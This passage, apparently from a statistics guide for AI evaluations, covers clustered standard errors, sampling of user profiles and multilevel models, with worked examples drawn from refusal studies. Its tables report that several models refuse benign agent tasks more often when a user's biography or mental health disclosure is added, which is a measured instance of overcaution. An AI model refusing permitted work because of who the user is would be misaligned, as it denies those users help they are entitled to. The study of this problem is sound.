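| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
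| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

If the clusters in each test were of equal size, these ratios would imply a *ρ* of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. So it isn't safe to assume one typical value, even for two reading comprehension tests. The ratios are also based on standard errors for one model's score. In a paired comparison, some of the shared difficulty of a passage cancels out, so the ratios could be smaller.

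Prompts can also be related because a study has fewer distinct inputs than it appears to. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had models play survey respondents. Each panel had 500 respondents, but each respondent was defined only by four attributes, such as gender, age group, region and education, so a panel had between 57 and 120 distinct prompts. A model gave nearly the same answer each time it received the same prompt.

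Doudkin compared two ways of asking for answers, using 20 combinations of model and survey question. Resampling distinct prompts, with all their respondents, gave intervals a median of 2.27 times as wide as resampling individual respondents did. If repeats added almost no information, we would expect a ratio of about √(500/120) = 2.0 to √(500/57) = 3.0. All 20 intervals excluded zero under both resampling methods because the differences were large. Clustering more often changes the conclusion when an effect is only two or three ordinary standard errors from zero, as in the running example.

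### Mental health disclosure and 176 agent tasks

Yildirim's study of mental health disclosure has several results in that range. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model acts as an agent and uses simulated tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Eight models received 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign counterparts on similar topics. They received each task in three conditions:

- with no information about the user
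- with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel
- with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition"

A judge model marked a task as refused if the agent refused at any point, even after using some tools. The judge did not see the biography. These are the refusal rates in percent, some of them worked out from the differences that Yildirim reports:

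| Model | Harmful, no biography | Harmful, biography | Harmful, disclosure | Benign, no biography | Benign, biography | Benign, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 61.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5-mini | 44.3 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 59.1 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 | 38.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
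| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 19.3 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 15.9 |

Yildirim's text gives GPT 5-mini a benign refusal rate of 11.4% without a biography, but the reported differences fit only 1.1%.

Refusal mostly rose from each condition to the next, on benign tasks as well as harmful ones. Yildirim tested the changes with the exact McNemar test and then adjusted the p-values for having tested eight models in each comparison. Of the 48 tests on these rates, seven remained significant:

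- On harmful tasks, DeepSeek refused more with the biography alone (+9.1 points) and with the disclosure (+14.2) than with no biography. Gemini 3 Flash refused more with the disclosure (+8.0).
- On benign tasks, Haiku refused more with the biography alone (+8.5) and with the disclosure (+13.1), and so did Opus (+10.2 and +18.2).

All seven comparisons include the condition with no biography. The effect of the disclosure itself is the difference between the second and third conditions, and none of the 16 tests of that difference was significant after the adjustment. The closest was Opus on benign tasks, where refusal rose by 8.0 points, with a p-value of 0.013 before adjustment and 0.100 after it. The disclosure raised refusal in 12 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests there may be a real effect. But the models all received the same tasks, so those 12 results are not independent.

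A follow-up with three of the models replaced the mental health sentence with one about a chronic health condition or a physical disability. In direct comparisons between the three disclosures, no difference in refusal remained after adjustment, so the data can't establish that mental health has a special effect on refusal.

AgentHarm also has a score for how fully the agent completed a task. On benign tasks, the mental health sentence lowered DeepSeek's score by 3.6 points compared with the biography alone. The adjusted p-value for this same change was 0.081 in the main analysis of eight models and 0.042 in the follow-up with three, because the adjustment depends on the number of tests.

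The 176 tasks are not independent, although all of these tests treat them as if they were. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) includes four tasks for each harmful behaviour, so the 176 tasks cover only 44 behaviours. Each behaviour has a detailed version and one that leaves some details out, and each version comes with and without a hint about which tool to use first.

The design effect is therefore 1 + 3*ρ*. Yildirim does not report *ρ*, but we can see how much it would matter. The reported gaps and p-values reveal how the discordant pairs split in three of the comparisons. For Opus, for example, a net rise of 14 tasks with a p-value of 0.013 requires a split of 21 to 7. The table gives 95% intervals in percentage points, using the normal approximation:

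| Comparison | Split | Gap | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, harmful: none to biography | 20 to 4 | 9.1 | 3.8 to 14.4 | 1.8 to 16.4 | −1.5 to 19.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harmful: none to disclosure | 20 to 6 | 8.0 | 2.4 to 13.5 | 0.3 to 15.6 | −3.2 to 19.1 |
| Opus, benign: biography to disclosure | 21 to 7 | 8.0 | 2.2 to 13.7 | 0.0 to 15.9 | −3.6 to 19.5 |

At *ρ* = 0.3, the first two intervals still exclude zero, but their p-values rise to about 0.014 and 0.042, too high to be significant after adjusting for eight models. The Gemini 3 Flash result would lose significance after that adjustment before *ρ* reached 0.1. The three largest increases (DeepSeek's 14.2 points on harmful tasks, and Haiku's 13.1 and Opus's 18.2 on benign ones) would remain significant at 0.3, but might not if the four variants always changed together.

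The true *ρ* could be well below 0.3, since each task contributes one noisy outcome per condition. It is unlikely to be zero, because a hint about which tool to use hardly changes whether a request is harmful. Yildirim could settle this without rerunning any model, by grouping the existing results by behaviour and resampling the 44 behaviours.

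## Can a few profiles stand for a group of users?

Yildirim gave every model the same biography of one project coordinator, with or without a sentence about a mental health condition. Resampling the 44 behaviours would make the error bars account for related tasks, but the results would still describe only that biography. A model might respond differently to someone with the same condition but a different job or age.

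Statisticians call profiles fixed if a repeat of the study would use the same ones, and random if it would draw new ones. Treating profiles as fixed is right for the claim that these ten profiles differ, but not for the claim that women get more refusals than men.

Psychologists have argued about this mistake for decades. Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticised researchers who tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for variation between people but not between words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated two common tests, one allowing only for variation between people and the other only for variation between words. In extreme cases, each test's false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

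Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, made the same point about photographs. Participants in studies of implicit attitudes see pictures of particular Black and White people. Those pictures are a sample of the ones the researchers could have used, yet few analyses take this into account. The profiles in a refusal study are likewise a sample of possible profiles. Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model, a type of multilevel model that allows for variation in both participants and pictures.

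With only one profile per group, no statistical model can separate a difference between the groups from a difference between two individuals. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, therefore call for several examples of a category whenever the examples may differ from one another.

### The limit that profiles set

Suppose an evaluator compares two groups of users, with *J* profiles for each. Let *τ* be the standard deviation between profiles in the same group, meaning the typical distance between one profile's true refusal rate and its group's average. If the profiles are independent draws, the average of *J* profiles has a variance of *τ*²/*J*. The variances of the two groups add up, so even with perfect knowledge of each profile's refusal rate,

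standard error of the gap = √(*τ*²/*J* + *τ*²/*J*) = *τ*√(2/*J*)

With five profiles per group and a *τ* of 2 points, this is 2 × √(2/5), or 1.26 points. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so adding prompts can't bring the standard error below 1.26 points.

A real study also has variation from prompts and sampling noise. With *n* prompts asked once per profile, and the components assumed for the running example, the full variance is

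2*τ*²/*J* + 0.0191/*n* + 2 × 0.025/(*nJ*)

Here *τ* is a proportion (0.02), and 0.0191 is the variance of the gap between groups from prompt to prompt. The formula assumes that each profile shifts refusal by a similar amount on every prompt. These designs show how little extra prompts help:

| Prompts | Profiles per group | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 1.53 |
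| 4,000 | 5 | 40,000 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 10 | 8,000 | 1.18 |

Doubling the number of profiles improves precision more than using ten times as many prompts, at a fifth of the cost in responses.

The usual multiple of 2.8 standard errors would put the minimum detectable effect at 3.5 points for five profiles per group. But the evaluator has to estimate *τ* from only ten profiles, which calls for a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. That raises the multiple to 3.2 and the minimum to 4.0 points. The table gives the limits for a *τ* of 2 points and an unlimited number of prompts:

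| Profiles per group | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.26 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 1.1 |

All these figures double if *τ* is 4 points. For a true gap of 3 points and a *τ* of 2, five profiles per group give at most 55% power. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) describes the same ceiling in psychology. As the number of participants grows without limit, power approaches a maximum that depends on the stimuli and may be low.

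If the evaluator wrongly treats the profiles as fixed, adding prompts makes false positives more likely. Suppose the two groups don't differ and *τ* is 2 points. With five profiles per group, a test that ignores variation between profiles gives a significant result 27% of the time with 400 prompts and 68% of the time with 4,000. This happens because any two sets of five profiles differ a little by chance, and enough prompts will make that difference significant.

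Writing the profiles in matched pairs can lower the limit. The two profiles in a pair share a biography and differ only in the attribute of interest, such as Yildirim's biography with and without the disclosure. If the two versions' refusal rates have a correlation of 0.8, the limit for five pairs is 0.57 points instead of 1.26. Matched pairs measure the effect of changing only that attribute, which may not equal the gap between real groups, because their members also differ in other ways.

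### Clustering by prompt and by profile

Clustering only by prompt treats the profiles as fixed, and clustering only by profile treats the prompts as fixed. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new prompts and new profiles can combine the two, as with templates and topics:

variance = variance by prompt + variance by profile − variance by prompt-profile combination

The third term removes the overlap between the first two. With one response per combination, it is the unclustered variance.

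For 400 prompts and two groups of five profiles, the expected variance is 0.73 + 1.90 − 0.30 = 2.33 squared percentage points. Its square root gives a standard error of 1.53 points, the same as before. The evaluator should first subtract each prompt's average refusal rate across all ten profiles from that prompt's labels. Otherwise, the large differences between prompts inflate the subtracted third term and make the standard error too small.

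Clark's remedy, a statistic called min *F*′, is nearly the same calculation, but it adds the two variances without subtracting their overlap. Forster and Dickinson found it very conservative when one source of variation was small, which fits with counting the overlap twice.

Two-way clustering works poorly with few profiles, because the middle term is estimated from too few clusters. If differences between profiles dominate the variance, a test with the usual cutoff of 1.96 produces false positives about 12% of the time with five profiles per group and 6% with 20. The variance left after the subtraction can also be smaller than one of the first two terms, or even negative. Using the larger of the two one-way standard errors is then more cautious. With one profile per group, the middle term is always zero, so the error bar contains no information about other profiles.

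### One number per profile

With few profiles, it is safer to calculate one refusal rate for each profile and compare the rates with a t-test. Suppose ten profiles receive the same 400 prompts, with these results:

| Group | Refusal rates of the five profiles (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 12 |
| B | 12, 13.5, 14.5, 16, 19 | 15 |

The variances within the groups are 5.0 and 7.1 squared points, so the standard error of the gap is √(5.0/5 + 7.1/5) = 1.56 points. The 3-point gap is 1.93 standard errors, below the cutoff of 2.31 for a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.09, and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. Treating the 2,000 responses in each group as independent would give a p-value of about 0.005.

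A permutation test doesn't assume that the rates are normally distributed. There are 252 ways to divide these ten rates into two groups of five, and 28 of them give a gap of at least 3 points in either direction, so the p-value is 28/252, or 0.11. With three profiles per group, there are only 20 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so the test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level.

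The t-test treats the prompts as fixed. If the 400 prompts happen to be ones on which the groups differ unusually strongly, all the profiles in a group shift together, and the spread between profiles doesn't reflect the shift. Adding the prompt component, 0.0191/400, to the variance raises the standard error from 1.56 to 1.70 points. Leaving it out makes little difference in a study with hundreds of prompts and a handful of profiles, which is where the t-test makes most sense. With few prompts and many profiles, two-way clustering is better.

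To compare a group of profiles with no profile, the evaluator can calculate the difference in refusal rate between each profile and the no-profile baseline, then test whether the average difference is zero. Every difference uses the same baseline responses, so an error in the baseline shifts them all equally and doesn't affect their spread. Asking the baseline prompts several times reduces this error.

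### Five biographies per identity

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) studied whether a user's introduction affected refusals by GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but the study shows how much can depend on a few profiles.

Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write the profiles. For each identity, it produced five short biographies in a single message, to make them varied. The identities covered politics, gender, ethnicity, age and support for each National Football League (NFL) team. The model then received 45 requests for censored information, such as how to obtain someone's medical records, and 30 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning political requests. Li and colleagues had kept only requests that the model refused for some but not all of 22 trial profiles.

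They compared identities with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the differences between groups are large relative to the remaining variation. Their analysis had terms for the request, the identity and the combination of the two, but none for the individual profile. It therefore counted 225 results per identity for the censored requests (45 requests times five profiles), although these came from only five profiles.

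The published sums of squares give the size of the gaps. Each result appears to be a count of refusals in ten responses. For two identities with 450 results in total, the sum of squares is 450 × (gap/2)². The value for gender is 12.8, which gives a gap of 0.34 refusals in ten, or 3.4 percentage points. The same method reproduces the political gaps that Li and colleagues report directly, which suggests that the method is right.

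The last column below shows how large the standard deviation between profiles in a group could be before a t-test on the profiles' averages would no longer find the gap significant:

| More refusals for | Than for | Requests | Gap (points) | ANOVA p-value | Largest standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | right-leaning | 32 | < 0.01 | 22 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | left-leaning | 28 | < 0.01 | 19 |
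| Asian-Americans | Hispanics | censored | 13.7 | < 0.01 | 9 |
| Asian-Americans | White Americans | censored | 11.8 | < 0.01 | 8 |
| Asian-Americans | Black Americans | censored | 8.7 | < 0.01 | 5 |
| Women | Men | censored | 3.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The political results are convincing because refusal rates would have to vary enormously among profiles with the same politics to explain them. The gender result holds only if profiles of the same gender have almost identical refusal rates.

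Li and colleagues found evidence that such profiles differ. They generated two sets of Black profiles and compared them with each other, then did the same with two sets of White profiles. Refusal of political requests did not differ significantly between such same-identity sets, but refusal of censored requests did. In the gender comparison, a gap had to reach about 2.8 points to be significant. If the noise was similar in the same-identity comparisons, two sets describing the same identity differed by nearly as much as the women and the men. The gender gap is therefore weak evidence about women and men in general, though it may be real for these ten biographies.

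Li and colleagues limit their claims to "a particular set of personas" and write that their profiles are not a representative sample of any real group. They also conclude that random variation between sets of personas can affect refusal of censored requests.

The ethnicity results are harder to judge. The gaps are large, but Li and colleagues point out that biographies written in one message are not independent. If the first biography influenced the other four, the five may resemble each other more than separate draws would, and a t-test would understate the uncertainty. The opposite could also have happened if the model made each biography unlike the earlier ones. One set per identity isn't enough to tell which happened, but a new study could avoid the problem by requesting each biography in a separate conversation.

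The same weakness affects the finding in the title. Los Angeles Chargers fans had the highest refusal rate of any team's fans on all three types of request. Their rates were 5, 7 and 10 percentage points higher than those of Philadelphia Eagles fans. But all three types of request followed the same five Chargers biographies, so the three results do not independently confirm the finding.

Even within a set, one profile can differ substantially from the rest. Li and colleagues scored how closely the refusals for each profile resembled those for conservatives rather than liberals. Four of the five Hispanic profiles scored between −0.28 and −0.21, while the Cuban-American one scored −0.05. Cuban-Americans also vote differently from most other Hispanic Americans, so the difference may be real rather than noise. The average for "Hispanic users" therefore depends on how many of the five profiles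 are Cuban-American.

Adding more profiles would not correct a bias that they all share. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that papers such as Judd and colleagues', which recommend using many stimuli, implicitly treat any set of stimuli as a representative sample. It argues for choosing stimuli so that any effect comes from the hypothesised cause. In Li and colleagues' study, the female profiles mention their gender and the male ones do not. Asian-American and Hispanic profiles always name the country the family came from, while Black and White ones may not. A hundred more biographies written from the same instructions would probably repeat these differences, so the standard error would shrink but the estimate would still be biased. Naming a country can't fully explain the Asian-American result, though, because the Hispanic profiles also name one and met the fewest refusals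 of the four groups.

### Resampling whole profiles

The cluster bootstrap can also draw whole profiles instead of whole requests. Recent studies of AI memory illustrate this with different numbers of profiles, although they measure how well assistants use memories, not how often assistants refuse.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether memory systems delete facts when a user asks them to. They used 1,742 questions about 50 simulated users, each with one profile and one long history. Questions about the same user share both, so they resampled the 50 users. The leading system's overall score was 2.5 points above the next one's, with an interval from −2.4 to 7.6, and they treated the two as tied. Its lead of 14.5 points over another system had an interval from 9.5 to 19.8.

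With ten profiles, results are more fragile. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether assistants act only on arrangements that the user has accepted. They resampled the ten profiles and repeated the analysis leaving out one profile at a time, which can show whether a single profile drives a result. The improvements they tested stayed positive under resampling, but not all were statistically significant.

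A "cluster bootstrap" may not treat the profiles as the clusters. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory helps an assistant learn how a user likes to interact. They simulated four users, based on television comedy characters, and gave each one 28 final test sessions. Storing memories in a file improved accuracy by 9.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 15.6. Their bootstrap resampled the test sessions within each user but always kept the same four users, so the interval applies only to those users.

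The average gains for the four users were 19.6, 9.5, 4.8 and 4.5 points. A t-test on these four numbers gives an interval from −1.7 to 20.8 points, which includes zero. Bootstrapping the four users instead would be misleading because all four gains are positive. Every resample would have a positive average, so the interval would exclude zero no matter how much the users differed.

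## When is a multilevel model worth fitting?

A multilevel model is worth fitting when an evaluator needs more than the average gap and its error bar, and has enough prompts and profiles to support the extra estimates. The model also estimates how much the effect varies between prompts and between profiles, and it improves the estimate for each profile by drawing on the others. If the evaluator only wants the average gap and has a response to every prompt in every condition, clustered standard errors, t-tests on profile averages or resampling usually give the same answer with fewer assumptions.

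### The terms of the model

Suppose the evaluator writes 20 biographies, each with and without a sentence about a health condition, and asks 400 prompts with all 40 versions. Let *x* be 1 with the sentence and 0 without it, and let *p* be the probability that the language model refuses prompt *i* for biography *j*. A logistic multilevel model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *uᵢ* + *vⱼ* + (*β* + *sᵢ* + *tⱼ*)*x*

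The left side is the logarithm of the odds of refusal, or log-odds. On the right, *α* is the log-odds for an average prompt and biography without the sentence, and *β* is the average amount the sentence adds. The other four terms are deviations from these averages. The random intercepts *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* shift a prompt's or biography's starting level, and the random slopes *sᵢ* and *tⱼ* change the effect of the sentence.

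The regression assumes that each kind of deviation follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and it estimates the four variances:

| Term | Question that its variance answers |
|---|---|
| *uᵢ* | How much do prompts differ in how often the model refuses them? |
| *vⱼ* | How much do biographies differ in refusal, even without the sentence? |
| *sᵢ* | Does the sentence matter more for some prompts than for others? |
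| *tⱼ* | Does the sentence matter more for some users than for others? |

The variance of *sᵢ* measures how much the effect varies between prompts, in log-odds. The variance of *tⱼ* limits how much the evaluator can learn about users in general from 20 biographies, however many prompts the evaluator uses. The model has no separate term for sampling noise because *p* already determines how often repeated responses differ.

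With repeated samples, the regression also needs a term for each combination of prompt and biography, or it will count the repeats as independent evidence. Such combinations can account for much of the variance. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) fitted a multilevel model to the scores of seven language models on multilingual benchmarks. On understanding tasks, differences between the language models made up 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning tasks, the largest share, 46.3%, came from combinations of benchmark and language model, so an average reasoning score is misleading. In a refusal study, a similar result for prompts and biographies would mean that users with a given biography get more refusals on some prompts and fewer on others, with little overall difference between biographies.

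The design determines which terms the evaluator can estimate. The evaluator can estimate a separate slope for a biography only if it appears both with and without the sentence. If the evaluator compares five women's biographies with five men's, each biography belongs to only one group, so the model can include an intercept for each biography but not a slope. It can still include a slope for each prompt, because each prompt appears in both groups.

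### Partial pooling

Some profiles will show large gaps by chance, especially if they come with few prompts. Suppose the average gap across many profiles is 3 points and the true gaps have a standard deviation, *τ*, of 2 points. One profile shows a gap of 9 points on 100 prompts, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The evaluator could report 9 points and ignore the other profiles, or report the average of 3 points for everyone. A multilevel model does something in between:

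estimate = *w* × own gap + (1 − *w*) × average gap, where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + standard error²)

Here *w* is 4/(4 + 6.9), or 0.37, so the estimate is 5.2 points. The formula treats the average and *τ* as known, whereas a full model estimates them at the same time.

| Profile | Prompts | Own gap (points) | Weight on own gap | Pooled estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9 | 0.37 | 5.2 |
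| B | 400 | 9 | 0.70 | 7.2 |
| C | 100 | −3 | 0.37 | 0.8 |

The estimate for profile A moves further than the one for profile B because profile A's data are noisier. Profile A's 95% interval also narrows, from 3.8 to 14.2 points before pooling to 2.1 to 8.3 points after. Profile C appeared to lower refusal, but its pooled estimate is slightly above zero.

Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can make the estimate for a truly unusual profile worse. In Li and colleagues' study, it would have pulled the estimate for the Cuban-American biography towards those for the other four Hispanic ones, although the difference may have been real. The calculation assumes that the evaluator knows nothing in advance that sets one profile apart. Any such known difference belongs in the regression as a predictor.

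### From log-odds to percentage points

The coefficient *β* is hard to interpret on its own. Take the original running example, with one profile, and fit a regression with a random intercept for each prompt but no slopes. Every prompt's odds then change by the same factor, which the discordant pairs put at 20/8, or 2.5, so *β* is ln(2.5), or 0.92. To reproduce the four counts, the prompts' log-odds need a mean of about −7.8 and a standard deviation of about 6.4. An evaluator might convert the coefficient to percentage points in any of these ways:

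- Applying the odds ratio of 2.5 to the overall refusal rate of 12% gives 25%, a rise of 13 points.
- Setting the random intercept to zero gives the effect on an average prompt, whose refusal probability rises from 0.04% to 0.11%, or by less than 0.1 points.
- Predicting every prompt's probability in both conditions and averaging the differences gives 3 points, the gap in the data.

The results differ because most prompts have refusal probabilities near 0% or 100%, where a change in odds has little effect on the probability. The paired odds ratio was larger than the overall one for the same reason.

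For the full model, the procedure is:

1. Predict the refusal probability for each prompt and biography without the sentence, including their estimated deviations.
2. Predict it again with the sentence.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second and average over all the combinations.
4. Repeat this for many plausible values of the parameters to get an interval.

This gives the gap for the prompts and biographies in the study. To make a claim about new ones, the evaluator instead draws new deviations from the fitted normal distributions in steps 1 and 2, which widens the interval.

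This choice is easy to overlook because both intervals come from the same regression. When Llewellyn and colleagues lowered their estimate of one attack's success rate from 31% to 26%, the interval also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%. Allowing for related prompts would normally widen an interval, but theirs averages over the clusters in the benchmark and leaves out uncertainty about which clusters another benchmark would contain.

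### Two simpler regressions

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) model the overall refusal rate directly, without random terms. The evaluator specifies a rough pattern of correlation, such as equal correlation among all responses to the same prompt. GEE uses this pattern to weight the data, then calculates clustered standard errors. A wrong pattern reduces precision somewhat, but the standard errors remain valid if there are many clusters.

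A linear regression with clustered errors is even simpler. It predicts the label, 0 or 1, from the condition, so the coefficient is already in percentage points. When the condition is the only predictor, the predictions are the two observed refusal rates, so they can't fall below 0% or above 100%, a problem critics raise with linear regression.

| Method | Result in the running example | What it describes |
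|---|---|---|
| Multilevel logistic regression | odds ratio of 2.5 | the change for a given prompt |
| Logistic GEE | odds ratio of 1.29 | the change in the overall rate |
| Linear regression, clustered errors | 3 points | the change in the overall rate |

Neither of the simpler methods improves the estimates for individual profiles or estimates how much the effect varies. Standard GEE software handles only one kind of cluster, whereas linear regression can cluster by both prompt and profile.

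A multilevel model can also be more precise than a simple average. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, compared the approaches on simulated data and on 22 language models' answers to three benchmarks. Multilevel models and simple averages gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions, but the multilevel models gave narrower intervals. NIST, which published the work, notes that this added precision requires more assumptions and holds when the model is well specified.

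In the same analysis, the language models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. Compared with the logical fallacy tasks, their answers to the penguin tasks were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but their performance varied more from question to question. Two sets of prompts with the same refusal rate could differ in the same way.

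### Where multilevel models fail

Many prompts get the same label every time. If a regression gives each prompt its own unrestricted coefficient, a prompt that the model always refuses has infinite estimated odds of refusal, and the software returns an arbitrary large number or an error. Statisticians call this separation. Random intercepts avoid it by pulling the estimates for such prompts towards the others, but they assume that log-odds follow a bell curve across prompts, which fits poorly if nearly all prompts are either always or never refused. In the running example, the average prompt has log-odds of −7.8, or one refusal in about 2,400 responses. Five responses per prompt are too few to check that figure.

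Separation can also affect a whole profile, if the model never refuses anything when given that profile. A Bayesian analysis keeps the estimate finite by using a prior that makes extreme log-odds unlikely. But the data show only that the refusal rate is very low, so the exact coefficient depends on the prior.

A multilevel model can also fail when there are few profiles, because the estimated variance between them can easily be zero. Suppose the refusal rates of five profiles have a true standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator runs 100 prompts with each. With the sampling noise assumed for the running example, the usual estimate of the variance is exactly zero about 18% of the time. The model then treats the five profiles as if they didn't differ, and its error bar is too small for a claim about users.

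A prior on the standard deviation keeps its estimate from being exactly zero and carries the uncertainty about it into the final interval. But five profiles contain so little information about the spread that two reasonable priors can give noticeably different intervals. Sometimes it is better not to fit the model. Uppadhyay and colleagues left a third group of tasks out of their main analysis because it covered only 12 languages from a narrow range, too few to separate the effects of script and language family.

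Leaving out random slopes is a more common mistake. A regression with only random intercepts assumes that the condition has the same effect on every prompt and profile, so its standard error keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds prompts. Barr, Levy and colleagues argued from simulations in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013) that researchers testing a hypothesis should include every random term that the design justifies. Some journals and reviewers came to enforce their advice to "keep it maximal" as a rule.

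Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) showed in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that following that rule can reduce power. They simulated experiments in which 50 people respond to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds. When the effect was the same for every person and item, the maximal model detected it 36% of the time, compared with 46% for a model with only random intercepts. The maximal model's false positive rate was 3.0%, below the intended 5%, so it was stricter than necessary.

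Omitting random slopes that are needed is a more serious mistake than including unnecessary ones. The largest slopes that Matuschek and colleagues simulated had a standard deviation of 120 milliseconds for both people and items. With slopes that large, the formulas for their design imply that a model with only random intercepts would find a nonexistent effect about 43% of the time.

Their solution is to start with the maximal model and remove random terms as long as the fit does not become significantly worse, using a significance threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05. In their simulations, this recovered much of the lost power when the slopes were small, and the false positive rate stayed close to the maximal model's highest rate. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, describes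 the maximal and data-driven approaches as the two predominant philosophies.

In refusal studies, whether to keep a random slope should probably depend on whether it is for prompts or profiles. 400 prompts are enough to test whether the prompt slopes matter. A test on only five or ten profiles will often miss real variation between them, and removing the profile slope limits the conclusion to those particular profiles. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about users in general should keep the profile slope or use a t-test on the profiles' averages.

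Some maximal models are too complex for the data, so the software fails to find a stable solution or reports a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 between intercepts and slopes. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) attribute most such failures to the model's complexity rather than the fitting algorithm. Bayesian software usually returns an answer anyway, but Bates and colleagues found that weak priors don't solve the underlying problem. Stronger priors can solve it if the evaluator has good reasons for them.

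### What HiBayES adds

The UK AI Security Institute has built multilevel models into a software package for AI evaluations. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe Bayesian multilevel models for data with several layers, such as repeated answers to questions within subjects. They recommend these models especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and argue that fitting all the estimates together removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons.

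For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The multilevel model puts overall performance midway between the two percentages, which is more sensible if both subjects matter equally, but simply averaging them gives nearly the same result.

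In Luettgau and colleagues' data, which have thousands of responses and a single answer to each question, the multilevel model adds almost nothing to the precision of a subject's score. They conclude that conventional error bars are much too narrow, but they compare 95% intervals from their model with bars of one standard error. Their intervals run from 44% to 49% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning, and the ordinary binomial 95% intervals are practically the same, at 44.2% to 49.8% and 83.1% to 84.9%.

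A multilevel model adds more in Luettgau and colleagues' example with AI agents. Four language models attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with about ten attempts per task and setting. Most tasks were always or never solved, much like prompts that a model always or never refuses. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, in which each task and setting has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. With mean *p* and precision *φ*, this distribution has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/(*φ* + 1). A small *φ* puts most of the probabilities near 0 or 1, which a normal distribution of log-odds can do only with a very large standard deviation. In the running example, a *φ* of about 0.3 would reproduce the correlation of 0.76 between responses to the same prompt.

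The beta-binomial model predicted the GAIA data better than the ordinary one, but it isn't always the practical choice. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes another tool from the same institute, for deciding when to stop collecting responses during an evaluation. It uses a normal distribution of log-odds instead, because that was computationally more reliable in simulations.

The priors need checking before anyone reuses these models for refusals. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation between subjects is below 0.2 in log-odds, yet the two subjects differed by 1.8. The mismatch did little harm because each subject had more than a thousand responses. Applied to profiles in the running example, the same prior would make a standard deviation above about 0.6 percentage points unlikely and would practically rule out the 2 points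 assumed in the pooling example. Pilditch's prior for the spread between items is much looser, with 95% of its weight below 3.0 in log-odds.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the HiBayES models with three other methods, including the cluster bootstrap. The estimated effects of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the Bayesian model than under the bootstrap. This stability is an advantage if the estimates are also accurate, but a strong prior makes even inaccurate estimates more stable. An evaluator can check the prior's influence by refitting the model with a wider prior and reporting both results.

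### Fifteen personas and sixteen language models

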